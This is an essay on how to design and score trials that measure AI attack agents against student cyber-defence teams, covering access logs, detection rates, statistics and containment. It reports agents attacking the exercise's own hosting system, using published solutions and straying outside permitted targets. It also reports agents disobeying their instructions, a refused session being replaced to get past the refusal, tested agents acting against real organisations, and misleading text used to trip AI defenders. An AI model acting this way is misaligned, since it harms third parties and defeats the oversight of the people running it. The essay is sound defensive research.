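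An uptime requirement helps the attacker. A company that finds an intruder on a server at night can often take the server offline until morning, but students lose points for every service check they miss. The attack agent may therefore keep access that a real company would have cut off. Organisers could reduce this advantage by letting teams announce short shutdowns without a service-level penalty. The missed checks should still earn no points, so that teams don't overuse shutdowns.

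### Recovery charges

Recovery requests need the same labels as outages, to separate damage caused by the attacker, such as a wrecked server that staff have to rebuild, from students' own mistakes, such as locking themselves out.

*Timely Feedback in Unstructured Cybersecurity Exercises* (Vykopal, Ošlejšek and colleagues, 2018) includes the scoreboard of an exercise at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, where 20 security professionals in five teams defended networks for six hours. In a separate column for help from staff, two teams lost 4,000 and 9,500 points, and the other three lost none. But the organisers deducted points both for restoring machines and for granting temporary remote access, so the column alone doesn't show how much of the help teams needed because of the attacks.

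Researchers should measure an attack's damage by the number of rebuilds and the hours until the service came back, and use points only for ranking the students. The Northeast regional's point penalty rises as a team requests more rebuilds, so the same attack would seem 13 times as damaging to a team that had already requested six as to one that had requested none.

This measure is weak because good teams repair their own servers. An agent might use up two hours of a skilled student's time without the team asking for help. The outage record will show some of that work, but not repairs made while the service kept running, so the recovery figures are a minimum.

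### Injects as a fixed workload

A trial without injects would test the agent against eight people whose only job is to watch for it, and most companies don't have such a team. In the earlier example, four injects due within an hour took 44% of the team's time.

Every team needs the same injects at the same times, even when teams face different attackers. Officials should also grade the responses, because students will skip a task they know earns no points and go back to defending.

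The grade should stay out of the attacker's result. The top two teams at Masaryk University show why:

| Team | Services | Attacks | Injects | Users' requests | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| T1 | 91,843 | −8,500 | 9,000 | −1,100 | 91,243 |
| T5 | 92,230 | −5,000 | 3,600 | −400 | 90,430 |

T1 won by 813 points because it was much better at injects, even though the attackers took 70% more points from it than from T5. The totals alone make it look as if the attackers did slightly worse against T1.

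Leaving out inject grades misses one kind of harm, since students who are fighting an intruder may submit work late or do it badly, which would hurt a real company. The grades are too noisy to use, but researchers can report how many injects each team submitted on time alongside the attacker's results.

The trial's records should also include the time of each inject. If an inject requires teams to open a file-transfer service for two hours and the agent gets in through it, the researcher should be able to see that the organisers created the opening.

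### An access log in place of penalties

Red-team penalties count only what attackers report and officials accept. They show little about how long the attacker stayed, and in the Northeast they stop growing once a team reaches the penalty cap. Organisers may still want penalties for ranking the students, who would otherwise have less reason to keep intruders out. For the attacker's result, researchers need a log with an entry for each intrusion:

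- the machine, and whether the attacker had an ordinary user's access or an administrator's
- how the attacker got in
- when the access began
- when it ended, and what ended it

The people running a trial also have to decide beforehand what counts as one intrusion. At the national final, qweary's AI agents kept a list of 44 ways back into 13 machines, which could count as 44 intrusions or 13. The simplest rule is to count one unbroken period of access to one machine as one intrusion, however many backdoors the attacker has there. If the students remove the attacker completely and it returns, that counts as a second intrusion.

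Access counts even when the attacker isn't using it. Early in the final, qweary forged a "golden ticket", a credential that lets an attacker log in as any user in Active Directory. The blue team's actions forced qweary to forge it again more than once on the first day. After that, qweary left it unused until the second day, when it still worked because the students hadn't completed the two password resets that would have cancelled it. A record of attacks would have no entries for the hours it went unused, although qweary could have returned at any moment.

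Software should record the times of attacks. At Masaryk University the red team entered successful attacks by hand, and one participant complained that some had happened much earlier than the timeline showed. If an attacker gets in at 10:00, the students report it at 10:15 and the attacker logs it at 10:20, the log will show the students' report five minutes before the intrusion.

An AI attack agent is easier to log than a human attacker, because every command it runs passes through a program that can save it. The agent's own summary isn't a sufficient record, though. During the final, qweary noticed that the agents weren't erasing their command history, although their instructions told them to. A researcher relying on those instructions would have been wrong about what traces the students could find.

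The log should also record failures. At the final, several red-team members' agents refused to attack the simulated industrial control systems, which would look well defended if the log held only successes. The log should also show how agents gained access. In one test by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, an agent reached 19 of 27 flags on a training network, but it had looked up published solutions, and the researchers could verify only 14. Some agents that couldn't get further began attacking the system that hosted the exercise. Access gained in these ways shouldn't count as a defeat for the students.

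The hardest part is confirming that the attacker still has access. If a program on each machine tests the backdoor every few minutes, the students may notice the test and find the backdoor through it, which would make the trial overstate how well they detect attacks. Organisers could instead inspect copies of the virtual machines from outside, where the students can't see the check, or test access only at random times and discard any detection that began with a test. Both methods leave some uncertainty about when access ended.

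### What to report about the attacker

The log, the service checks and the incident reports together give six measures:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Time to first access | Time from the agent's start to its first entry in the log |
| Hosts held over time | Hours of access, added up over all machines |
| Share of intrusions detected | Different intrusions matched by a correct report, divided by all logged intrusions |
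| Share of reports that are correct | Correct reports divided by all reports |
| Time to removal | Time from gaining access to a machine until losing all access to it |
| Service loss caused | Failed checks charged to the attacker, divided by all checks, with each service weighted by its value |

For example, an agent that holds a web server for six hours, a mail server for three and a workstation for one has 10 host-hours. In an eight-hour event with ten machines, that is 12.5% of the 80 possible host-hours.

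Time to first access is of little use as a measure unless every team starts under the same conditions. In the Southeast, attackers have access before the students begin, so the time would be zero. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave their defenders a 30-minute head start on two other networks, and on one of them the defenders used it to set up firewall rules before the first scan. A trial could give defenders a head start or start both sides together, but it could not give attackers access beforehand.

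The average time to removal can mislead because many intruders may still be present when the event ends. Suppose the students remove 12 of 40 intruders, after 30 minutes on average, and the other 28 stay until the end. The 30-minute average alone would make the defence look quick, so the researcher should also report that 70% of the intruders were never removed.

Any one of these measures can mislead. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran their attacker on a company network without a defender and then against each of two AI defenders. The first row gives the better of two undefended runs:

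| Defender | Time until it detected the attacker | Machines taken | Length of attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 11 of 13 | 4 h 11 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 2 hours | 6 of 13 | 12 h 9 min |
| alias2-mini, a smaller model | About 20 minutes | 11 of 13 | 4 h 45 min |

The smaller model noticed the attacker much sooner, but the attacker still took as many machines as in its better run without a defender. The smaller model had left default passwords on the monitoring systems, and after four hours it locked itself out. The exact figures could easily change, because each defender faced the attacker only once. The results without a defender also varied, and the attacker took only six machines in the run where some workstations crashed. The table still shows that a defender can detect an attacker without stopping it.

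Testing the scoring on an idle participant would also be sensible. Iannacone and Bridges (2019), in *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities*, recount that a competitor in a contest between automated hacking systems simulated an idle entry and concluded that it would have come third. In a trial, an idle attack agent should have no host-hours and cause no service loss. If the people labelling the outages attribute any to it, they are probably attributing too many to the real agent.

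### Matching incident reports to the log

A report should count as correct if it names the right machine, gives a time when the attacker had access and describes what the attacker did there. It can be correct even if the students don't know how the attacker got in.

Suppose the log contains 40 intrusions and a blue team submits 15 reports. Twelve of the reports each match a different intrusion. The other three are false alarms caused by the scoring engine, an employee's forgotten password and a scheduled backup. The team detected 12 of 40 intrusions (30%), and 12 of its 15 reports (80%) were correct.

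Researchers need both figures, because a team can raise either one at the expense of the other:

| Reports | Correct reports, each on a different intrusion | Intrusions detected | Reports correct |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | 12 | 30% | 80% |
| 60 | 30 | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 5% | 100% |

The second team found far more, but it also sent 30 false alarms that somebody would have had to investigate. The third team reported only findings it was certain of.

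Duplicate reports change the share of intrusions detected but not the share of reports that are correct. If the 12 correct reports covered only nine different intrusions, the team would have detected 22.5% of the intrusions, and 80% of its reports would still be correct. If one report correctly described three intrusions, it would count as three detections but only one report.

The scoring rules also affect these numbers. Unsure students have more reason to stay silent in the Northeast, where a wrong report can lose points, than at Iowa State, where it can't. A trial can use either rule but has to use the same one for every attacker. It should also credit every correct report, whether or not an attacker has filed a finding.

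This arguably measures reporting instead of detection. A busy student may spot a strange account and delete it without telling anyone. The 30% in the example is therefore the share that the team reported, and the team may have noticed more. The log helps a little because it shows intrusions that ended without a report, but some of those may have ended when a routine password change removed an intruder nobody knew about.

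Asking the students afterwards would help more. At Masaryk University, Vykopal and colleagues showed each team a timeline of the attacks against it straight after the exercise and let participants mark whether they had recognised each one. Only seven of the 20 participants answered, since answering was optional. In a trial, researchers could require answers and collect them before the attackers explain what they did. Students may still claim to have recognised attacks they missed, so their answers should be kept separate from the reports.

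### Published schemes that compare both sides' records

Several groups have scored defenders against a record kept by the attackers, but all of their schemes would need changes before being used in a trial. *Scalable and automated Evaluation of Blue Team cyber posture in Cyber Ranges* (Bianchi, Bassetti and Spognardi, 2023) proposes the most detailed scheme, in which both sides fill in forms using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. The attackers enter the technique, the target, the start time and the outcome. The defenders enter what they think happened and what they did about it. A program turns each form into a tree and compares the two trees.

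The comparison gives four scores:

- **Comprehension:** whether the team identified the attackers' tactic and technique.
- **Defence:** whether it knew how to respond.
- **Implementation:** whether it carried out the response.
- **Responsiveness:** the gap between the start times on the two forms.

A team that names a related but wrong technique can get partial credit, which suits teaching because a near miss shows some understanding. In a trial of an attack agent, it matters more whether the students found the right machine.

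The program discards any entry on the defenders' form that has no match on the attackers' form. As described, the scheme therefore seems not to penalize wrong guesses, so a team could list every technique it could think of. Researchers could detect this by calculating the share of a team's reports that were correct. Bianchi and colleagues also average the four scores into one, which hides the differences a researcher would want to see. They were still designing a working platform, so they give no results from a real exercise.

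*Synthetic APTs* (2026) measures detection time from the raw logs of both sides instead of from forms, which people may fill in late. An AI model played five different attackers against an AI defender on two networks. Detection time ran from the attacker's first observable action to the first sign of it on the defender's side, and a person checked the resulting report against the logs. An alert or a log entry counted as a detection even if the defender did nothing about it. That would be too generous to human defenders, who may never read the log. For them, detection time should end when somebody acts on the intrusion or records it.

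| Scheme | Attackers' record | Defenders' record | Main change a trial would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vykopal and colleagues | Successful attacks, entered by hand | Optional answers after the event | Automatic times and compulsory answers |
| Bianchi and colleagues | A form for each attack | A form for each detected attack | A penalty or separate count for wrong guesses |
| *Synthetic APTs* | Raw logs | Raw logs | A person's action as the sign of detection |

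Iannacone and Bridges describe another approach, from research on detecting networks of infected computers. It multiplies each detection by 1 + e^(−αi), where i is the number of the time period and α sets how quickly the bonus fades. A detection in the first period (i = 0) counts double. With α at 0.5, one in the fifth period (i = 4) counts about 1.14 times. Rewarding early detection makes sense, but the result depends on the chosen α, a problem that reporting the detection times avoids.

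That method's practice of counting infected machines rather than suspicious connections is worth keeping, because it prevents a single noisy machine from dominating the result. Counting one intrusion per machine has the same effect.

### Making detection costly for the attacker

CCDC attackers lose no points when students notice them. They may lose their access, but they can try again at once, and some want to be seen. At the national final, one group made a blue team's mouse cursor enormous and then filled the screen with hundreds of cursors.

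A trial that ignores detection will favour agents that try everything as fast as possible. A real intruder who wants to steal data quietly can't do that, because a company that notices may call in specialists and shut the intruder out for good. In one run by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the attacker set off 4,157 alerts in 32 minutes. After the AI defender blocked it, the attacker spent about six more hours trying to get back in, without success. Nothing in the scoring discouraged it from setting off so many alerts.

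The organisers of a 2010 contest called iCTF tried to give attackers something to lose. According to Iannacone and Bridges, an attacker's score on a service was

T = ∫ A × (C − D) dt

where A is the strength of the attack, from 0 to 1, C is 1 while the service is in use, and D stands for the attacker's risk. The organisers simply set D to 1 whenever the service was not in use. If a service is in use for three hours out of eight, a full-strength attack lasting all day scores 3 − 5 = −2, while a perfectly timed one scores 3. This rewards patience, but the attacker loses the points whether or not anybody noticed.

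StealthCup, a contest run by the Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT), ties the cost to actual alerts. Kern, Steffan and colleagues (2025), in *StealthCup*, describe the first event, in which 52 people in 12 teams attacked identical copies of a company network with an industrial control system attached. Security monitoring programs watched each copy, and every alert added to the attacking team's penalty:

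P = Σ(w × a)

Here a is the number of alerts of one severity from one program, and w is the weight for that program and severity. The lowest penalty won. For two of the programs, the weights were:

| Program | Critical | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wazuh, which mainly watches individual machines | 50 | 3 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Suricata, which watches network traffic | 500 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

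An attacker who set off two high Suricata alerts, five medium Wazuh alerts and 200 low Wazuh alerts would have 60 + 5 + 10 = 75 points. One critical Suricata alert would add 500 points, as much as 10,000 low Wazuh alerts, so blindly guessing passwords was hopeless.

Teams could see their alerts almost immediately. They could also reset the network and their penalty, which changed the passwords and locked them out for 15 minutes. Resets after the first raised a multiplier on the penalty. AIT's *StealthCup 2026* (2026) announced a second contest in Québec on 31 October, again with live alerts and penalized resets.

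In 2025, eight teams achieved the first objective, which was to create an administrator account for the whole company. Only one achieved the second, which was to put the industrial controller into an unsafe state. That team won the overall cup but came last for stealth on the first objective. A researcher would want to report both results, since an agent that causes widespread damage but is easy to detect poses a different danger from one that quietly takes over a single account.

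Alert scoring has a clear advantage for AI trials. Software can apply it to every run in the same way, with no students or judges. But an alert is only a chance for somebody to notice, and with human defenders it would miss a good deal:

- **Alerts nobody believes:** Kern and colleagues checked the alerts from three teams' runs. For two of them, 93% to 95% of Wazuh's alerts were false, which is up to 20 false alerts for each one that might have been real. Students would soon start to ignore them.
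- **Attacks that set off no alert:** Of the 32 techniques the attackers used, 11 triggered nothing in any of the seven monitoring set-ups. A person might still notice a strange account or get a call from an employee who can't log in.
- **The response:** StealthCup had no blue team, and its organisers had switched off automatic blocking. An attacker lost points for an alert but never lost a machine because of it.
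- **The defenders' own choices:** CCDC students can add, tune or switch off monitoring. The same attack would earn a larger penalty against a team with more sensors, even if nobody on that team looked at them.

Live alerts also give the attacker information that a real intruder seldom has. Kern and colleagues saw penalties drop steeply as teams learned what triggered the monitoring. An AI agent with unlimited resets might learn to avoid one set of monitoring rules without becoming stealthier elsewhere.

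In a trial with students, scoring should therefore depend on what the students notice. One way is to split the agent's host-hours on each machine into those before and after the first correct report. If one agent holds machines for 60 host-hours, 10 of them before a correct report, and another holds them for 30, 25 of them before a report, the first is better at keeping access after the students discover it, perhaps because it has more ways back in than they can close. The second is better at staying hidden, and would worry a company more if it were trying to steal customer data.

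This measure needs no invented weights, but it depends on students reporting promptly. A report written an hour after the discovery would credit the attacker with an extra unnoticed hour. Researchers could instead use the discovery time stated in the report if the students' command records support it. They could then report StealthCup's alert penalty alongside the host-hours. A high alert penalty and many unnoticed hours would mean that the students missed an agent that was easy to detect with the tools they had.

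## Comparison groups, sample size and what a result would show

Suppose an AI attack agent spends a day in control of most of the machines that eight student teams are defending. Many people would conclude that AI can now break into real companies. The argument has four premises:

1. The AI attacker beat these teams.
2. The AI was the cause.
3. The teams resemble working defenders.
4. The network resembles a company's.

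Conclusion: the AI threatens real companies.

A careful trial can test the first two premises directly. The other two depend mostly on evidence from elsewhere.

### Beating the teams

CCDC attackers nearly always get in somewhere. At the 2026 Western regional, one human attacker broke into every team's router, so an AI that gets into all eight networks may have done no more than a person would. Researchers can check whether it did by comparing the AI with human attackers on a measure they chose before the event.

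The choice of measure can reverse the result. In *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 40 people attacked copies of the same network for eight hours, half of them with an AI agent, and the agent was also run alone. The agent alone scored 76 points for the weaknesses it found, while people without AI averaged 26.75. But three of the 20 people without AI got from the outer zone of the network to the internal machines, and the agent alone never did.

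A trial also needs a run with no defenders, like the one Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues included in their comparison. If the agent holds 60 host-hours against the students and 62 on an undefended network, the students hardly slowed it down.

### Three kinds of attacker

An agent's success might be due to the expert who directed it or to the tools that expert had prepared. To find out, a trial needs three groups: human attackers without AI, human attackers with AI, and AI alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used a similar design with four groups: experts, novices without AI, novices with AI, and AI alone.

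The results from Yu and colleagues show why all three are needed:

| Attacker | Average score | Reached internal machines |
|---|---:|---:|
| People without AI | 26.75 | 3 of 20 |
| People with AI | 65.95 | 13 of 20 |
| AI alone (one run) | 76 | No |

Researchers studying the AI alone might have concluded that the internal machines were safe, but the same AI reached them in most cases with people redirecting it when it got stuck.

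Human attackers' scores also vary widely. The highest score in the study, 158, came from someone working without AI, but half the people in that group scored 13 or less. A trial with a single group of human attackers could therefore make the AI look very effective or useless, depending on who volunteered. It needs several groups, and the AI should be assigned at random. Yu and colleagues paired people with similar experience, then randomly gave the AI to one person in each pair.

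Every attacker should have equal time and the same starting access, which is easy to get wrong. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had ten professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. The best AI agent came second to a professional who had already researched the network extensively before receiving the machine to attack from.

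Researchers should also record what each attacker spends. Lin and colleagues tested two versions of their own agent. The version that cost about $59 an hour scored 95.2 and the one that cost about $18 an hour scored 53.2, though they also used different models. At the Western regional, the AI budget for the whole red team was $100, the same as for one student team, until qweary asked for about $100 per attacker.

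The trial also needs a rule for refusals. One of qweary's AI sessions began refusing all attack work, and qweary had to start a new one. Nobody can do that when the AI works alone, so the researchers have to decide beforehand whether software may start a new session.

### Rotating the attackers

If every team faces human attackers on Friday and the AI on Saturday, the students will have a day's practice before they meet the AI. Suppose this practice raises the share of intrusions they detect from 30% to 40%. The AI will look ten percentage points easier to detect, even if it is just as stealthy as the human attackers. If half the teams face the AI first, teams will detect an average of 35% of intrusions by each type of attacker.

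With three attackers there are six possible orders, one for each of six teams:

| Team | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | Human with AI | AI alone |
| 2 | Human with AI | AI alone | Human |
| 3 | AI alone | Human | Human with AI |
| 4 | AI alone | Human with AI | Human |
| 5 | Human | AI alone | Human with AI |
| 6 | Human with AI | Human | AI alone |

Each kind of attacker appears twice in every round and follows each of the others equally often. This plan works exactly with six or twelve teams but not with eight.

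Each round also needs a new network, because students would already know the passwords and flaws of one they had seen before. Organisers could build three versions with different weaknesses and give all the teams the same version in each round. If one version is harder to defend, all three kinds of attacker benefit about equally.

Rotation doesn't remove every effect of learning. The comparison will still be biased if students learn much more about catching people from facing a fast AI than they learn about catching AI from facing people. Researchers could look only at the first round, before teams have learned from earlier rounds, but with six teams, only two would face each attacker.

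The attackers also learn between rounds. Researchers can erase an agent's memory, but people remember what worked. Bringing in new people for each round would solve this and provide a wider sample of human skill. Six teams over three rounds would need 12 groups of human attackers, half of them working with AI. If each group were a pair, that would be 24 people, fewer than the roughly 30 attackers at the 2026 Western regional.

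Time is a tighter limit. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-generated attacks at CIDeX 2025, a cyber defence exercise in Singapore. Over three days, each of the six defending teams faced two attacks designed by people but only one generated by AI. A 16-hour regional could fit three rounds of just over five hours each, but short rounds favour attackers who work fast over those who wait.

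### Whether the defenders should know

Companies seldom know whether a person or a program is attacking them, so the students shouldn't know either. A team that knew it was facing an AI could leave misleading text for it to read. The red team at the Western regional used a similar trick against the AI blue team, whose agents then switched off their own services. The trick would be worth testing separately, but it would spoil a comparison between human and AI attackers.

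Researchers could tell everyone beforehand that they will face all three kinds of attacker, without revealing the order. Students may still recognize the AI by its speed. To check, researchers could ask the students after each round to guess what had attacked them. If they were right much more than a third of the time, they could probably tell the attackers apart.

Some exercises make this guess part of the task. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ вышел на киберполигон. На Standoff у хакеров появились цифровые напарники*, describes a Russian event where security teams from banks, telecoms companies and other organisations spent eight hours investigating attacks by people and AI agents. The teams had to work out which attacks came from people and which from AI agents, and the most accurate team won a separate award.

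Defenders' impressions of an attack don't reliably show how many machines it compromised, so a study also needs access logs. The participants in Singapore didn't know which attacks AI had generated, and they rated all the attacks almost equally challenging and believable. Yet the two human-designed attacks compromised 11 and 28 machines, while the AI-generated ones compromised 3 and 4.

### How few teams there are

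Suppose eight teams each face human attackers and, separately, the AI alone, and researchers note which attacker did better against each team. If the two are equally good, each team's result is like a coin toss. The sign test calculates how often eight fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the actual results.

If the AI and the human attackers were equally good, which of them did better against each team would be like a coin flip, and eight teams would give 2⁸ = 256 equally likely outcomes. Suppose the AI does better against seven of the eight. One outcome has the AI ahead against all eight teams and eight outcomes have it ahead against seven, so nine favour the AI at least this strongly. Another nine favour the humans at least as strongly. The two-sided p-value is therefore 18/256, or 0.07, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. With ten teams, a 9–1 split gives 2 × (1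 + 10)/1,024, or 0.02.

A small trial can easily miss a real difference. Suppose the AI truly does better against 75% of all such teams:

| Teams | Least uneven split with p below 0.05 | p | Chance that the trial finds the AI's advantage |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 8–0 | 0.008 | 10% |
| 10 | 9–1 | 0.02 | 24% |
| 12 | 10–2 | 0.04 | 39% |
| 20 | 15–5 | 0.04 | 62% |
| 30 | 21–9 | 0.04 | 80% |

With eight teams, researchers would miss this advantage nine times out of ten, so a 7–1 split is not evidence that the attackers are equal. The 95% confidence interval for the share of such teams against which the AI does better runs from 47% to almost 100%.

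Yu and colleagues had enough pairs for a sign test. The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs (p < 0.001). Lin and colleagues concluded that their ten professionals were too few for such tests. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of AI help with fixing software flaws, calculated that it needed 60 participants to detect a medium-sized effect.

Comparing all three kinds of attacker makes the problem worse, because three comparisons are more likely than one to produce a striking result by chance. A common correction lowers the threshold for the strongest comparison to 0.05/3, or about 0.017, which even a 9–1 result doesn't meet. Naming one main comparison in advance is better.

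A test that uses the size of each difference can extract more information from a small number of teams. If seven of eight teams differ in one direction and the eighth differs in the other direction by the smallest amount, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test gives a p-value of 0.016. But researchers have to choose the test before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick whichever one gives the answer they like.

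Regionals and the national final have about eight to ten student teams each, so a trial with 30 teams would have to combine several events or use a larger event. The 2025 Western qualifier had 27 student teams, and one invitational had 45. An AI agent could probably attack 45 networks at once if someone paid for it, but only 8 to 12 human attackers came to that invitational. The number of human attackers may therefore limit the trial more than the number of student teams.

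### Why service checks don't enlarge the sample

The sample size is the number of teams, not service checks, because checks on the same team are not independent. In the earlier ten-service example, eight teams get 960 checks each, or 7,680 in total. But if a name-lookup server is down for two hours, all 24 of its failed checks have one cause.

Suppose a team fails 24 of 960 checks against human attackers and 48 of 960 against the AI, and all 24 extra failures come from one such outage on a single server. A test that treats every check as independent would give a p-value of about 0.004, so one broken server would make the difference between the attackers look highly significant.

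Statisticians estimate the effective number of observations with

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of checks per team and ρ is how strongly checks within a team resemble each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Even if ρ is only 0.1, 960 checks are worth about ten independent ones. Checking twice as often would still leave about ten. Only more teams would add much information about how the attacker does against teams in general.

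Repeated rounds have the same limitation. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) compared human operators with automated defenders over 134 simulated attacks, about 30 for each type of defender. Randomizing the conditions before each attack is good practice, but 30 attacks on one person would show how that person defends but little about defenders in general.

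### Students and working defenders

One objection to the third premise is that students are beginners. In *Cyber Teaming and Role Specialization in a Cyber Security Defense Competition*, Buchler, La Fleur and colleagues (2018) studied how strong teams differed from weak ones among the eight at the 2017 Mid-Atlantic regional. Observers rated each team's cooperation, and the students reported their own skills and experience. The two least experienced teams averaged about a year and a half of competing, and between a third and 60% of their members said they were still in training. The strongest group of teams averaged 3.4 years and had almost no trainees.

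Teams that covered more roles kept their services running better. More experienced teams wrote better incident reports, once the researchers controlled for cooperation and the number of roles. But none of these measures clearly predicted how well a team held off the red team, which is the result closest to what an AI trial would measure. Eight teams may be too few to show a pattern, or the red-team score may depend more on the attackers than on the defenders.

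At the previous year's regional, students wore badges that recorded face-to-face contact. According to *Cybersecurity teams that don't interact much perform best* (2018), the more successful teams had less contact, probably because everyone already knew their job. On injects, however, teams with more contact did better.

Beating a team of trainees is weaker evidence of an AI's ability than beating an experienced team, so researchers should report each team's results alongside its experience.

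*The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018) found that experienced professionals had no clear advantage over students specialising in security when assessing software vulnerabilities. *Further Evidence on a Controversial Topic about Human-Based Experiments* (2025) found that professionals didn't outperform students on a stressful software engineering task either. But neither experiment involved defending a live network. Working defenders also know their own systems, have better monitoring and can call in outside specialists.

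On the other hand, many small companies have no security staff, so eight alert students may defend a network better than those companies could. The third premise is more plausible for a small firm than for a bank.

The best way to settle this is to include some professionals, who already take part in such exercises. *Traffic and log data captured during a cyber defense exercise* describes a Czech event in 2019 where 20 people from public bodies and critical infrastructure defended networks in teams of four. Even three professional teams could reveal a large gap. If all three did better against the AI than all eight student teams, the two-sided p-value would be 2/165, or about 0.01. If the groups overlapped, the trial would provide little evidence of how similar they are.

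### A competition network and a company's

A CCDC network differs from a company's in ways that help both sides:

| Feature | Whom it mainly helps |
|---|---|
| Deliberate weaknesses, such as default passwords | Attackers |
| Defenders who first see the network that morning | Attackers |
| An announced start | Defenders |
| An event that lasts only a day or two | Defenders |
| Eight people looking after about ten machines | Defenders |

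Company staff have had months or years to learn their network and fix its worst flaws. But they don't know when an attack will come, and an intruder can wait weeks for a holiday or a mistake. Nobody has measured these differences, so we don't know whether they cancel out.

Organisers could measure the effect of an unfamiliar network by giving half the teams access to it a week early. If the prepared teams remove the agent in minutes and the unprepared teams never do, the result would mostly show how dangerous an unfamiliar network is. With so few teams, only a large effect would be detectable.

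Comparing attackers requires less realism than estimating how often the AI gets in, because a weak network is weak for every attacker. But its weaknesses may suit one attacker better than another. The AI-generated attacks in Singapore relied largely on published software flaws, while one of the human-designed attacks used none and instead exploited the way Active Directory works. A network full of outdated software would have favoured that AI system over the people, and a company that installs its updates would have stopped much of what it did. Whether software is up to date matters less for newer models, which can find unpublished flaws.

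Lin and colleagues ran their test on a real university network, but the defense was less realistic because the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious activity that they would normally have blocked. CCDC uses an artificial network, but people are really trying to defend it.

No single network can represent companies in general. Geller (2026), in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*, reports that two simulated attacks by the US government's cybersecurity agency had very different outcomes. Iannacone and Bridges note the same problem in research on intrusion detection, where a method that works on one network may do much worse on another.

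### From the trial to real companies

Even if all four premises hold, criminals still need access to the AI. If the researchers switched off the model's safeguards, the result would show what a stolen model, or a freely available one of similar ability, could do.

But there is already good evidence for the conclusion without a trial. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that two OpenAI models broke into the UK government's most difficult test network. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists attacks outside the laboratory, including a large espionage campaign in 2025 that Anthropic said was almost entirely the work of AI. Booz Allen sells security services, so it has an interest in alarming readers, but real intrusions are still better evidence of a threat to companies than a student competition is.

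A trial would add estimates of how much alert people slow an AI attacker down and how the AI compares with human attackers under the same conditions. A win for the students wouldn't show that companies are safe, because an attacker can try many of them. At $168 a run, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on the UK network, an attacker who succeeds against one company in 20 would pay about $3,360 per break-in.

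### Consent, containment and education

After an ethics review, Buchler and colleagues explained their study to all 64 students in one session before the competition, and the students agreed to take part. The researchers only observed them, whereas an AI trial would change what happens to the students, and a student may find it hard to refuse in front of teammates who want to take part. Private consent forms would help, as would holding the trial at an invitational, where students wouldn't have to accept it to reach the national final.

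Some teams will still refuse to let researchers use their data, as one of 24 did in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (2026). If one of eight teams refused, only a 7–0 split among the rest would give a p-value below 0.05. The consent form should also state who will see the students' commands and chatbot conversations, and whether researchers will publish them.

Containing the agent is harder. In July 2026, agents that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), counts 19 such instances in 122 attempts and no known harm. According to CyberScoop, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off safeguards, so they hadn't escaped.

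Human supervision isn't enough to keep an AI agent within its permitted targets. In the study by Yu and colleagues, 15 of the 20 people with AI went outside those targets at least once, compared with two of the 20 without it. The group with AI took 505 forbidden actions, most of them by four people, and the group without it took 8. CCDC teams have nearly identical networks, and in the Mid-Atlantic competition one digit in an address separates one team's online shop from another's. An agent that strayed into another team's network would harm students who were supposed to be facing a different attacker, and would spoil the data for both teams.

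Firewalls outside the agent's control should therefore block everything except its assigned network and the connection to its AI model. Lin and colleagues also had someone watch each agent throughout, who could stop it by ending the program, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection. None of their agents went outside the permitted targets.

Finally, the students come to learn, and an agent that destroys every server in ten minutes and keeps them down all day would teach them very little. Organisers could restore a team's network after an hour of total failure and record that hour as a success for the attacker. AI attacks don't necessarily teach less than human ones. Participants in Singapore rated what they had learned almost equally for both, but experts had chosen those attacks in advance, and only 75 of 129 participants gave usable answers.

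Students usually learn a lot when the attackers explain what they did. In a rotated trial, these explanations have to wait until after the last round, because they would change how the teams defend against the next attacker. Each team could then get a fuller account of the attack from the agent's log than most human attackers could give from memory.
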